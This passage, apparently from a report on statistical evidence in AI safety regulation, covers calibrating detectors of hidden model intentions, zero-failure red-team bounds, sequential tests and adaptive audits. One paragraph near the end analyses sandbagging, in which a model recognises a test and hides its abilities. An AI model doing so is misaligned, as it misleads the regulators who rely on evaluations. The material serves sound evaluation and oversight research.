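Amram then adds up the scores of several answers and calls the method persona-header likelihood evaluation (PHLE). If the answers were independent and the base model's probabilities were the true ones, the sum would be the log likelihood ratio for "this model has the harmful prompt" over "this model has no hidden prompt". The sum is in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the likelihood ratio by about 2.7.

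A randomly chosen answer from the model with the harmful prompt scores higher than one from the model without it only 62% of the time. When the scores of 30 answers from each model are summed, the model with the harmful prompt scores higher 94% of the time. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance when Amram showed it both prompts and asked which had produced the answers.

### What 10 nats are worth

The base model's probabilities are not the true ones, because the base model did not write the answers. To measure the effect, Amram fitted a logistic regression to labelled answers, assuming equal prior odds:

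P(A | Λ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aΛ + b)).

A calibrated score has a slope a of 1 and an offset b of 0. Across eight comparisons, the slopes for single answers ranged from 0.11 to 0.75 and were typically about 0.3. Taken at face value, a raw score of 10 nats implies a likelihood ratio of about 22,000, but at a slope of 0.3 it corresponds to 3 nats, a ratio of about 20. This lowers the support from very strong to moderate on the ENFSI scale. Stronger evidence is exaggerated more, because the proper ratio is roughly the raw ratio raised to the power 0.3.

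For sums of 30 answers, several comparisons also had a large offset. Amram's other prompts included ones that expressed a love of owls or of trains, and some tests used number sequences instead of advice. Applying the fitted slopes and offsets to the same raw sum of 10 nats gives very different ratios:

| Comparison | Slope | Offset | Proper ratio for a raw sum of 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret harm or no prompt, advice | 0.19 | −2.13 | 0.8 |
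| Secret harm or secret friendship, advice | 0.30 | +0.19 | 24 |
| Owls or trains, advice | 0.35 | +3.48 | about 1,100 |
| Owls or trains, numbers | 0.77 | +1.18 | about 7,200 |

The sum in the first row is very weak evidence against the harmful prompt, although before correction it looks like overwhelming evidence for it. A regulator who needed a ratio of 4.75, as in the earlier illustration, would act on the raw figure but not on the corrected one.

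An offset of −2.13 over 30 answers is only about 0.07 nats per answer. A bias that small would be hard to notice in a single answer, but it is in the same direction every time, so the total error grows in proportion to the number of answers, even though adding answers improves the ranking.

The slopes are low because the score varies far more than the hidden prompt can account for. In Morrison's perfectly calibrated pair of normal curves, the variance equals the distance between the means. For single answers in the secret-harm comparison, Amram's figures imply means about 0.9 nats apart and a variance nearly five times that distance. The formula does work when the probabilities come from the right model. When Amram computed the same ratio with the model that wrote the answers and its real system prompts, the slopes were between 0.9 and 1.4.

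### Calibrating on the audited model's own answers

An auditor usually has no labelled answers from the audited model but can produce some. In Amram's procedure, the auditor gives the model each hypothesis in turn as a system prompt, collects its answers, scores them with PHLE and fits the slope and offset to those scores. The auditor then applies the correction to the score of each new answer and adds up the results. Amram tested this on 20 random splits of the questions, fitting on one half and evaluating on the other.

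The correction worked well. In the secret-harm comparison, the raw sums of 30 answers had a log-likelihood-ratio cost of about 3.1, where always reporting a ratio of 1 gives a cost of 1. The correction reduced this to 0.50, close to the 0.43 achieved by a correction fitted on the test questions themselves. Five of the eight comparisons were worse than no detector before correction, and none was afterwards. The remaining error mostly understated the evidence.

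But the correction didn't transfer. When Amram fitted it on answers from a different model family, scored by the same base model, the slopes on the test answers ranged from 0.1 to 8, where 1 would have been right. Amram also took the correction fitted on a comparison of owl and eagle prompts on number sequences and applied it to a comparison of secret harm with no prompt. The cost was about 1.3, so an auditor would have done better to ignore the detector.

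Even the successful test was a best case, as Amram acknowledges. The hidden intention came from a system prompt, so the auditor could reproduce it exactly. A model that acquired an objective in training may behave differently from the same model given a prompt describing it. If so, labelled answers generated with the prompt would represent the wrong population.

The choice of alternative hypothesis also matters. With a general header about an assistant that "has a hidden intention", PHLE separated the secret-harm answers from the unprompted model's answers about as well as before. But it also perfectly separated the owl-loving answers from the unprompted ones, although nothing in the owl prompt was secret. The general header mostly detected that the model had some system prompt. An auditor who compared only "hidden intention" with "no prompt" could therefore get a large ratio for a model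 whose system prompt contained nothing secret.

### Jev and the error that pooling hid

The second detector, Jev, was claimed to be calibrated. TypeSafe AI trained it to answer questions about a text with calibrated probabilities instead of written replies. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used it to check the outputs of five small language models for failures such as sycophancy, deception or unsupported claims. Of the 44 benchmarks assembled for the study, 31 were both usable and suited to a standard yes-or-no question.

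Expected calibration error is calculated by sorting the answers into ten bins by stated probability and averaging the gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency of failures. The error was 0.047 with all the benchmarks pooled, which is quite good, but the median within single benchmarks was 0.168. Small samples would give even a perfectly calibrated detector an error of about 0.074 here. On 24 of the 31 benchmarks, the error exceeded the 95th percentile of what chance would produce.

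Pooling can hide this kind of error because overestimates cancel underestimates. Suppose a detector reports 30% for every output, and the failure rate is 10% on one benchmark and 50% on another of the same size. Its pooled calibration is perfect, but it is off by 20 points on each benchmark. Jev's mean probability missed the actual failure rate by a median of 12.5 points, even though Jev still ranked outputs well within a benchmark. The gap was largest for social bias, where about 90% of the cases were failures and Jev's mean probability was 35%. Guo and colleagues note that the question for social bias didn't describe quite the same thing as the labels.

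Like someone using a single benchmark, a regulator who audits one model for one failure can learn little about that case from the pooled figure.

### Why prevalence shift leaves the likelihood ratio intact

A mismatch in base rates suggests an easy repair. Let f₁(s) be the probability of a score s among failures and f₀(s) its probability among other outputs. If a share π of the outputs are failures, then

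posterior odds = [π / (1 − π)] × [f₁(s) / f₀(s)].

In a prevalence shift, π changes to a new value π′ while f₁ and f₀ stay the same. This changes the prior odds but not the likelihood ratio, which does not depend on π. An analyst can therefore correct the old posterior odds by multiplying them by the new prior odds and dividing by the old prior odds.

Suppose a detector is calibrated on data in which half the outputs are failures, and it gives one output an 80% probability of failure. The posterior odds are 4 and the prior odds were 1, so the likelihood ratio is 4. If only 10% of outputs are failures in a new setting, the likelihood ratio is still 4, but the posterior odds are 4 × 1/9, a probability of about 31%.

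*Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (Negroni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies on this separation when it converts the outputs of speech-deepfake detectors into log likelihood ratios.

If the score distribution of the non-failures changes from f₀ to g₀, the correct likelihood ratio becomes f₁(s) / g₀(s), which is the old ratio multiplied by f₀(s) / g₀(s). That factor generally differs from score to score, so no single adjustment to the prior can correct for it. For example, if 40% of failures and 10% of non-failures used to score above some cutoff, scoring above it had a likelihood ratio of 4. If 30% of non-failures now score above it, the ratio is 1.33, whatever the prevalence. A change in the failures' scores affects the ratio in a similar way, through the numerator.

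Without labels, an analyst can easily mistake one shift for the other. In the last example, if 10% of outputs are failures throughout, 13% of all outputs pass the mark before the change and 31% pass it afterwards. An analyst who assumes that f₁ and f₀ are fixed can explain the 31% only by a rise in failures from 10% to 70%, and would give an output that passes the mark a 90% chance of being a failure, when the correct figure is about 13%.

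### Correcting Jev without labels, and with ten

Guo and colleagues tried a standard correction of this type. It starts from an assumed failure rate, rescales the detector's probabilities to that rate, takes their average as the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles. They measured F1, which combines the share of flagged outputs that are failures with the share of failures that the detector flags. With the usual cutoff of 50%, Jev's median F1 was 0.706. After the correction, it fell to 0.571 or 0.690, depending on the starting rate.

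Their slopes are also evidence against a pure prevalence shift. If Jev were calibrated apart from the prior, a shift would add a constant to its log odds and leave the slope at 1. The median slope within a single set of results was about 1.6 for yes-or-no questions, so Jev's probabilities were too close to the middle and understated the evidence. For multiple-choice versions, the median was about 0.65, so the probabilities were too extreme and overstated the evidence.

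Guo and colleagues got a larger improvement by fitting the cutoff on ten random labelled outputs from each benchmark, which raised the median F1 on the remaining outputs from 0.706 to 0.793. Much of the benefit from refitting came from four benchmarks where Jev ranked outputs well but rarely gave a failure a probability above 50%. On one of them, which tested whether a model could be persuaded to grant access, F1 was 0.095 with the standard cutoff and 0.928 with one fitted by cross-validation.

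The gain disappeared on the eight benchmarks with the most trustworthy labels, where the correct answer was known or someone had checked the scorer against human judgement. There, a cutoff fitted on ten labels reduced F1 by a median of 0.025. Ten labels may include only one or two failures, so the fitted cutoff can easily be worse than the default.

Besides, a better cutoff only sorts outputs into two groups. Unlike a calibrated likelihood ratio, it does not show how strongly a particular score supports either one. The cutoff that maximizes F1 also depends on the failure rate and on how F1 weighs missed failures against false alarms, which may differ from the regulator's weighting. To get a likelihood ratio, the auditor would have to fit a conversion to the labelled scores, and ten cases are too few to do that reliably.

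The labels also need checking. On a benchmark meant to detect sycophancy, Guo and colleagues found that the official label recorded whether the answer was correct. Jev's ranking scored 0.54 against that label, barely better than chance (0.5), but 0.71 when they relabelled the cases by whether the answer had moved towards the user's opinion. Calibrating to the official label would have given a ratio for correctness instead of sycophancy.

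### How a small mismatch among the negatives spreads

In *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*, Choi (2026) calculates how much damage a change in the scores of a few harmless cases can do when a screening procedure relies on the highest scores. The candidates in the paper are molecules being selected for laboratory tests, and a "null" is a molecule without the desired property. In an audit, the candidates would be outputs and the nulls would be outputs without the fault.

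The procedure compares each candidate with k labelled nulls and calculates a p-value:

p = (1 + number of labelled nulls that score at least as high) / (k + 1).

Suppose there are m candidates and the user wants at most a share q of the selected ones to be false on average. The procedure selects the R candidates with the smallest p-values, where R is the largest number for which the R-th smallest p-value is no more than qR/m.

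If the new nulls score like the labelled ones, this guarantee holds under any change in prevalence, because the comparison uses only nulls. A variant that also uses the share of nulls in the labelled data can fail. If nulls make up 20% of the labelled data and 80% of the new candidates, its share of false selections can approach 40% when the target is 10%. The two versions differ much as a likelihood ratio differs from a posterior probability.

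Neither version is safe if the null scores change. Choi's example has 999 labelled nulls and 2,000 candidates, 80% of them nulls, and the target for the expected share of false selections is 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000, and the procedure makes selections if at least 20 candidates have that value, since 0.1 × 20/2,000 is also 1/1,000. If each new null has a 1.5% chance of scoring higher than every labelled null, 24 will do so on average, and the chance of at least 20 is about 82%. Choi assumes that the real targets all score at the bottom, so everything the procedure selects is false, and the expected share of false selections is at least about 82%.

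This is a worst case, and a useful detector would also put some real targets near the top. But even for a good detector, the same 1.5% would make a likelihood ratio unreliable. Under the rule of empirical bounds, a score above all 999 labelled nulls might justify a ratio of up to about 1,000. If 1.5% of the new nulls score that high, the ratio for such a score is at most 1/0.015, or about 67, even if every real failure scores that high too.

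More labelled cases from the wrong population don't solve the problem. Let ε be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two null distributions give to any set of scores. Choi proves that this mismatch inflates the bound on false selections by at most a factor of 1 + (k + 1)ε, where k is the number of labelled nulls. The factor grows with k because more labelled nulls allow smaller p-values and therefore smaller selections, in which each false one makes up a larger share. Negroni and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice when they tried four sources of calibration data, with between 10 and 1,000 fake recordings per type of attack. Only one source brought the log-likelihood-ratio cost below 1, and with that source the number of recordings hardly mattered.

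Choi's remedy is a pilot, a random sample of the new population labelled before screening begins. An auditor could do the same with outputs from the audited model. If the older nulls may be unrepresentative and are added with a correction that keeps the guarantee, the procedure never selects a candidate that it would have excluded using the pilot alone. The drawback is that a small pilot can prevent the procedure from selecting only a few candidates. With 2,000 candidates, a target of 10% and a pilot of 100 labels, it selects either nothing or at least 199 candidates, so it cannot pick out a handful of faulty outputs however high they score.

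## Test runs with no failures, and what they rule out

PHLE and Jev give every output a score. A red-team run, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful, often yields only a count of failures, and the count is often zero. A failure is any attempt on which the model does the harmful thing, whether it answers a dangerous request or completes a dangerous task. The strength of a zero count as evidence of safety depends on how many attempts the testers made and how rare a failure the regulator is worried about.

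### How often an unsafe model passes

Suppose a model fails on each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent. It gets through one attempt with probability 1 − p, and through all n attempts with probability

P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n.

If p is above the permitted level, this is the probability of false certification, in which a model passes a test it should have failed.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this formula to eight evaluation suites. One of them, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts. A model that fails on 0.1% of such prompts will get through all 313 without a failure 73.1% of the time. For larger and smaller tests, the chance of a clean run is as follows:

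| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

To keep the chance of false certification below 5%, the tester needs n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) prompts with no failures, where p is the failure rate to rule out. That is 299 prompts for a rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1%, and nearly 30,000 for 0.01%. Seven of the eight suites have at least 299 prompts, so they are large enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, but the largest has only 2,100, so none can rule out a rate of 0.1%.

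The audit concerns the design of the suites. Kaur used each suite's prompt count but assumed the failure rates, so the results don't show that any real model passed when it should have failed. Two of the suites also measure something else. XSTest checks whether a model refuses safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes many more prompts. Kaur calculates that if the old model fails 1% of the time and the new one 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, another suite, the chance is 22.6%.

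### An upper bound on the failure rate

The formula also works in reverse. After a clean run, the tester can look for the highest failure rate that would still produce such a run with probability α. Setting (1 − U)^n = α and solving for U gives

U = 1 − α^(1/n).

When a test run has no failures, the Clopper-Pearson bound gives an upper limit on the failure rate. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) derives this bound from the exact binomial test. With α at 5%, zero failures in 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Zero failures in 2,100 prompts lowers the limit to 0.14%, or about 1 in 701.

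For small U, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so U is close to −ln(0.05)/n. Since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 520 prompts it gives 0.58%.

The 95% confidence in such a bound means that a tester who always calculates bounds this way will set them below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular model's failure rate is below 0.57%, because that chance also depends on how probable the different rates were before the test.

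### From a clean run to a likelihood ratio

To compare a low failure rate with a high one, divide the probability of a clean run under each:

likelihood ratio for "low" over "high" = [(1 − p_low) / (1 − p_high)]^n.

Zero failures in 520 prompts favours a failure rate of 0.1% over a rate of 1% by a factor of about 111. It favours "0.1% or less" over "1% or more" by at least that much, because a clean run is more probable at rates below 0.1% and less probable at rates above 1%. However, it favours 0.1% over 0.2% by a factor of only about 1.7.

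Suppose the regulator initially gives each rate a probability of 50%. After the clean run, the probability of the higher rate is about 0.9% if that rate is 1%, and about 37% if it is 0.2%. As in the earlier illustration, a regulator who counts a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm should require safeguards when this probability is above 20%. The same clean run therefore justifies lifting the safeguards if the higher rate is 1%, but keeping them if it is 0.2%.

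The tester needs many more prompts when a wrong release would be very harmful. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and treats releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. To justify release, a run with no failures must then be at least 100 times as likely under the acceptable failure rate as under the unacceptable one. If the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, that takes 915 prompts for an unacceptable rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

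A single failure can favour either the lower or the higher of two possible failure rates, depending on the rates being compared. With 520 prompts, a clean run, meaning one with no failures, favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14. One failure still favours 0.5%, by a factor of about 7, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. When the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, a clean run favours the lower one by a factor of only 1.3, and one failure favours the higher one by a factor of 1.5. One reproducible failure is normally enough to show that the model can do the harmful thing at all, whereas a clean run provides very little evidence that it can't.

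Skilled attackers can provide more evidence with fewer trials. Let q₁ be the probability that a red-team campaign breaks an unsafe model, and q₀ the probability that it breaks an acceptable one. A campaign that finds nothing favours "acceptable" by a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁). If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, the ratio is 9. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match this if unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. But if the attackers break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, the ratio is only 1.5. An attack success rate on its own doesn't distinguish these cases.

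To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a model they already know has the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their attacks on these models succeed. Testers also have to count each campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one in response to the last answer.

### Testing whether a capability is absent

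*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) treats absence as a claim that the tester has to prove. The null hypothesis is that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at a rate of p₀ or more. The tester can claim that the capability is absent, meaning that the success rate is below p₀, only if the results would be improbable under that hypothesis.

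The test doesn't have to demand zero successes. If it permits up to c, then n must be large enough that a model with a rate of exactly p₀ would have c or fewer successes at most 5% of the time. For a p₀ of 1%, the binomial distribution gives:

| Successes permitted | Trials needed | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% |

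The last column shows the test's power. A test that permits no successes is the shortest, but it fails a model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, about a quarter of the time. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones that reported no dangerous capability had too little power for the thresholds implied by their policy claims.

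Testing several capabilities raises the chance of at least one error. Suppose a model is exactly at the limit on ten capabilities, and the tests are independent. If each test has a 5% error rate, the tester will wrongly declare at least one capability absent about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so with ten capabilities each test needs 528 clean trials instead of 299.

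The Simes correction is less strict than Bonferroni. It uses the same kind of rising cutoff as Choi's screening procedure, 5% × i/m for the i-th smallest of m p-values. Ten p-values of 0.04 would all miss the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.005, but the largest meets the Simes cutoff of 0.05. This shows only that at least one capability is below its limit, and the tester needs an extended version to identify which. The method also requires tests that are independent or positively related in a suitable way.

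A regulator may not need either correction. If a model must pass every test to be released, a model that exceeds any limit could be released only by passing that limit's test by luck, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The corrections are for a developer who publishes a list of absent capabilities and wants the whole list to be right.

### A certificate based on Hoeffding's inequality

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a certificate that separates the political decision from the measurement. A public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer then samples inputs from that range and calculates an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the acceptable probability.

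The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent results between 0 and 1, the chance that the true average exceeds the observed one by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). If the developer observes no failures and must rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, then t is 0.01, and n must be at least ln(1/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²). That is about 15,000 trials without a failure, compared with 299 for the exact bound.

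Hoeffding's inequality needs so many trials because it covers any results between 0 and 1, including ones that vary as much as coin tosses. Rare failures vary much less. The required number of trials grows as 1/t² under Hoeffding and roughly as 1/t under the exact bound, so the gap widens as the limit t gets stricter.

Levy and Perl use the example of an automatic braking system for cars, borrowing aviation's one-in-a-billion limit and mentioning a confidence level of 99%. If each trial counts as one hour of operation, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10^18 trials without a failure, while the exact bound requires about 4.6 billion. At a million trials a second, the Hoeffding test would take about 73,000 years and the exact test about 77 minutes.

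Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding bounds are "notoriously conservative" and could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough. Their software averages per-input robustness scores instead of counting failures, so they need a more general inequality. The scores also depend on the model's confidence values following a normal distribution. When language models are given text with random typing errors, these values often fail a test for normality, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds. A regulator with simple pass-or-fail results could keep the two stages and use the exact bound.

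### When testers stop early or keep going

The fixed-size tests above assume that the tester chose n in advance and kept to it. Suppose a developer plans 299 trials and sees one failure. It extends the test to 473 trials, where one failure is acceptable, and after a second failure extends it to 628, where two are. Each stopping point meets the 5% standard on its own, but the full procedure passes a model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% about 9.3% of the time.

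Clinical researchers know well that repeatedly checking a trial's results against a cutoff meant for a single check produces too many false positives. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) simulates a trial with 20 such checks and finds a false positive rate between 13% and 15%, instead of the intended 2.5%.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, lets the tester check the results after every trial. The tester chooses two failure rates to compare, such as 0.1% and 1%, and tracks the likelihood ratio of the lower rate to the higher. Each clean trial multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. Each failure divides it by 10, which cancels the effect of about 254 clean trials. The tester accepts the lower rate if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and rejects it if the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). Here α is the permitted chance of passing a model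 that fails 1% of the time, and β is the permitted chance of holding back one that fails 0.1% of the time.

With α at 5% and β at 8%, the boundaries are 18.4 and about 0.084. A model passes if its first 322 trials are all clean. The fixed test with similar power, which permits one failure, always takes 473 trials, so the sequential test saves about a third in this case. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report an average saving of up to 40% when the capability is absent. But if one failure occurs and the test continues, the model needs 577 clean trials to pass, which is more than the fixed test takes.

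No sequential method can pass a model here on fewer than 299 trials without a failure. A model with a 1% failure rate has a slightly more than 5% chance of completing 298 trials without a failure, so any rule that passed models at that point would exceed the permitted error.

### E-values

Wald's boundaries are approximate, and the test requires a plan for when to give up. E-values avoid both problems. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence against a hypothesis, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) describes how to combine them. The tester multiplies the e-values from successive results and rejects the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis is at most α, however often the tester checks.

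An e-value is like the payoff from a 1 dollar bet against a hypothesis, at odds that are fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis is true. In that case no betting strategy makes money on average, so turning 1 dollar into 20 is strong evidence against the hypothesis.

The ratio from Wald's test, with a failure rate of 0.1% as the alternative, is an e-value against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 1% or more. Each clean trial multiplies the ratio by 0.999/0.99, and each failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the expected multiplier for one trial is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1, which equals 1. At any higher rate it is less than 1, because failures are more common. After 332 clean trials the ratio reaches 20, which is enough to reject the hypothesis at a 5% error rate.

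A test that can be stopped at any time needs 33 more trials than the fixed test, which needed 299. After 299 trials without a failure, the e-value is about 15. The developer can report this value and add more trials later, even if it hadn't planned to.

The tester has to choose the alternative before the results come in. An alternative of 0.5% requires 595 clean trials, while an alternative of zero requires only 299 but lets a single failure reduce the e-value to zero permanently.

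E-values can also have less power than conventional designs. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulated trial with 20 planned checks, a conventional design with cutoffs set for those checks detected the treatment effect 86.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for e-values. E-values did better when researchers monitored the results continuously. A regulator who can enforce a fixed schedule may therefore prefer a conventional design, while e-values suit a developer who tests whenever a new version is ready. Brannath and Fischer prove that tests based on e-values are formally equivalent to the adaptive designs that statisticians introduced for clinical trials more than 30 years ago, so medicines regulators are already familiar with something similar.

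### Audits that choose the next case as they go

A good red-teamer changes both the questions and the number of trials to focus on areas where the model seems weak, so the results no longer estimate an average failure rate. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) ask what an auditor can still conclude from such results. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a certain share of the total and on which the model's average score is below a limit q.

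The method tests two hypotheses. The first is that no failure mode exists, and evidence against it means the auditor has found a weakness. The second is that the search will settle, within the auditor's budget of m cases, on groups where the model fails, and evidence against it means the model has passed this particular audit.

Suppose q is 83% and the auditor bets that the model's accuracy on the chosen cases is 73%. Each wrong answer multiplies the e-value by 0.27/0.17, or about 1.6, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.73/0.83, or about 0.88. Seven wrong answers in a row would take it past 20. Zhou and colleagues also developed versions that learn how large a bet to place and allow for a period before the auditor has found the weakness.

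An auditor can declare a failure at any time, but a pass takes longer because the search might still find a failure. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with a 5% error rate, no valid method has more than a 5% chance of correctly passing a model before the m-th case.

The first experiment tested the method on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with simulated weaknesses in chemistry. Auditors that adapted to the results found the weaknesses much more often than those with a fixed plan. An auditor given the weak group in advance sometimes needed only 15 to 25 cases. The second experiment used a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from 81 clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The adaptive auditor came to focus on the weak categories without being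 given them in advance.

Auditors with a fixed plan often passed GPQA models that had a weakness. These passes were formally correct, because the hypothesis under test was that the auditor's search would find the weakness, and that was false. But a regulator could easily misread such a pass as a sign of safety. A pass supports the broader claim that the model has no failure mode only if the search is certain to eventually find any that exists. The experiments also considered only groups making up at least 5% of inputs, so even an excellent auditor could pass a model that fails on one request in ten thousand.

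### What a reported p-value can support

Many studies publish only a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is tempting to treat p = 0.05 as odds of 19 to 1 against the null. The statisticians Sellke, Bayarri and Berger derived a much lower limit. For p below about 0.37 and a broad class of alternatives, the Bayes factor against the null is at most

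1 / (−e × p × ln p).

A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio that averages over the possible alternatives. It can be at most about 2.5 at p = 0.05, about 8 at p = 0.01, and about 53 at p = 0.001. In the earlier illustration, a regulator needed a ratio above 4.75 to act. A study that reports danger at p = 0.05 would not reach that ratio, but one at p = 0.01 might.

The limit does not apply to a clean run of 299 trials, which has a p-value just under 0.05 against a failure rate of 1% but favours a rate of 0.1% over 1% by a factor of 15. The limit assumes that the p-value can take any value between 0 and 1, so that results stronger than 0.05 are possible. In a test of 299 trials, zero failures is the strongest possible result. A regulator should therefore ask for the counts and calculate the likelihood ratio directly, and use the limit only when just the p-value is available.

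In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on using Bayesian evidence for drugs and biological products. According to Sokolova and Sokolov, the draft gives sponsors three ways to define success. Sponsors can calibrate the analysis to a permitted rate of false positives, interpret the posterior probability directly, or base the criterion on the consequences of each decision. The third option is similar to the rule that weighs false alarms against misses.

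For a regulator who wants to limit false positives, repeated checks remain a problem even with posterior probabilities. In the same simulation, stopping whenever the posterior probability of a benefit exceeded 97.5% gave false positives about 13.5% of the time. To bring this down to 2.5%, Sokolova and Sokolov had to raise the cutoff to about 99.8%.

### Prompts that share a template

The binomial formulas treat every prompt as independent evidence. Test suites often contain many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Suppose the 520 prompts are 26 templates with 20 versions each, and the correlation between results within a template is 0.1. The beta-binomial distribution can model this by giving each template its own failure rate. A model with an average failure rate of 1% then has no failures in about 6% of runs instead of 0.5%,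 and the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures rises from 0.57% to about 1.06%.

Sampling several responses to one prompt causes the same problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A reader can estimate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts produce a harmful response, but can't work out how often a user would receive one. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, and none with the information on dependence needed to interpret it.

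### Tests that nobody ran

A clean run says nothing about abilities that the tests didn't cover, and it applies only to prompts like the ones in the test, which may be unlike real use. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when the harder tests are missing. They place dangers on a scale from 0 to 10 and give each part of the scale a detection rate, which is higher where testing is more thorough. If the rate is constant, the chance of missing everything between the threshold and the model's true level is

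P(miss) = e^(−detection rate × distance).

In their illustration, the threshold is at level 5. If the detection rate is 0.5 at every level, the tests miss a model at level 10 just under 10% of the time. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6 because nobody has built harder tests, the chance of a miss rises to about 40%. Testing four times as thoroughly below level 6 brings it back to about 10%, since the testers have a better chance of catching the model just above the threshold. But if the threshold itself is well inside the poorly tested range, the chance of a miss is over 80%, however good the easier tests are.

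These probabilities give likelihood ratios. Bova and colleagues assume no false positives, so a system below the threshold never triggers a detection. With complete tests, finding nothing is about 12 times as likely for a system below the threshold as for one at level 10. The ratio falls to 2.5 without the harder tests, and is at most 1.25 when the threshold is in the poorly tested range. For a system only just above the threshold, the ratio is close to 1 in every case. They chose the detection rates for illustration, and real dangers may not fit on a single scale.

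### Tests that don't draw out the model's full ability

Researchers disagree about what kind of limit an evaluation provides. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats results as lower bounds, because completing a task shows that a model can do it, and real use may bring out more. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on how badly a model will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. Which description fits a run with no failures depends on elicitation, the effort to draw out everything the model can do. The Clopper-Pearson bound applies only to the failure rate under the testing procedure used. If a determined attacker would succeed five times as often as the testers, the bound of 0.57% becomes about 2.9%.

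A model might also recognize the test and deliberately hide its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model above the threshold does this and never fails during testing. The probability of a clean run from a model with a true rate of 1% is then at least 10%, however many prompts the tester uses. For zero failures in 520 prompts, the likelihood ratio in favour of a true rate of 0.1% over 1% falls from 111 to about 5.7. The ratio can't exceed 10 even when the 1% rate is compared with a rate of zero. Beyond a few hundred prompts, the tester would gain more from evidence that the model isn't sandbagging than from a longer test.

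UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, takes a similar view of arguments that a model is too weak to be dangerous. It wants developers to explain why their test results are sufficient, for example by showing that the testers followed good practice against sandbagging and weak elicitation. It also thinks confidence in these arguments should fall as test results approach the threshold, because a small amount of undetected ability would then be enough to cross it.

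## Scores read against other models or against human workers

An evaluator can say that a result is close to a threshold only if both are on the same scale. Dangerous abilities have no natural units, so evaluators often build a scale from a reference group. A proposal written for the European Commission compares a model's benchmark scores with those of other models. METR, a research non-profit, compares models with skilled people, using the time people need for the same tasks. Both scales are useful for ranking models, but a regulator would need more data to treat a high position as evidence of danger.

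### Article 51 and the compute presumption

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act (2024) classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, based on criteria such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and market reach. According to RTR, the Austrian regulator, the Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users there.

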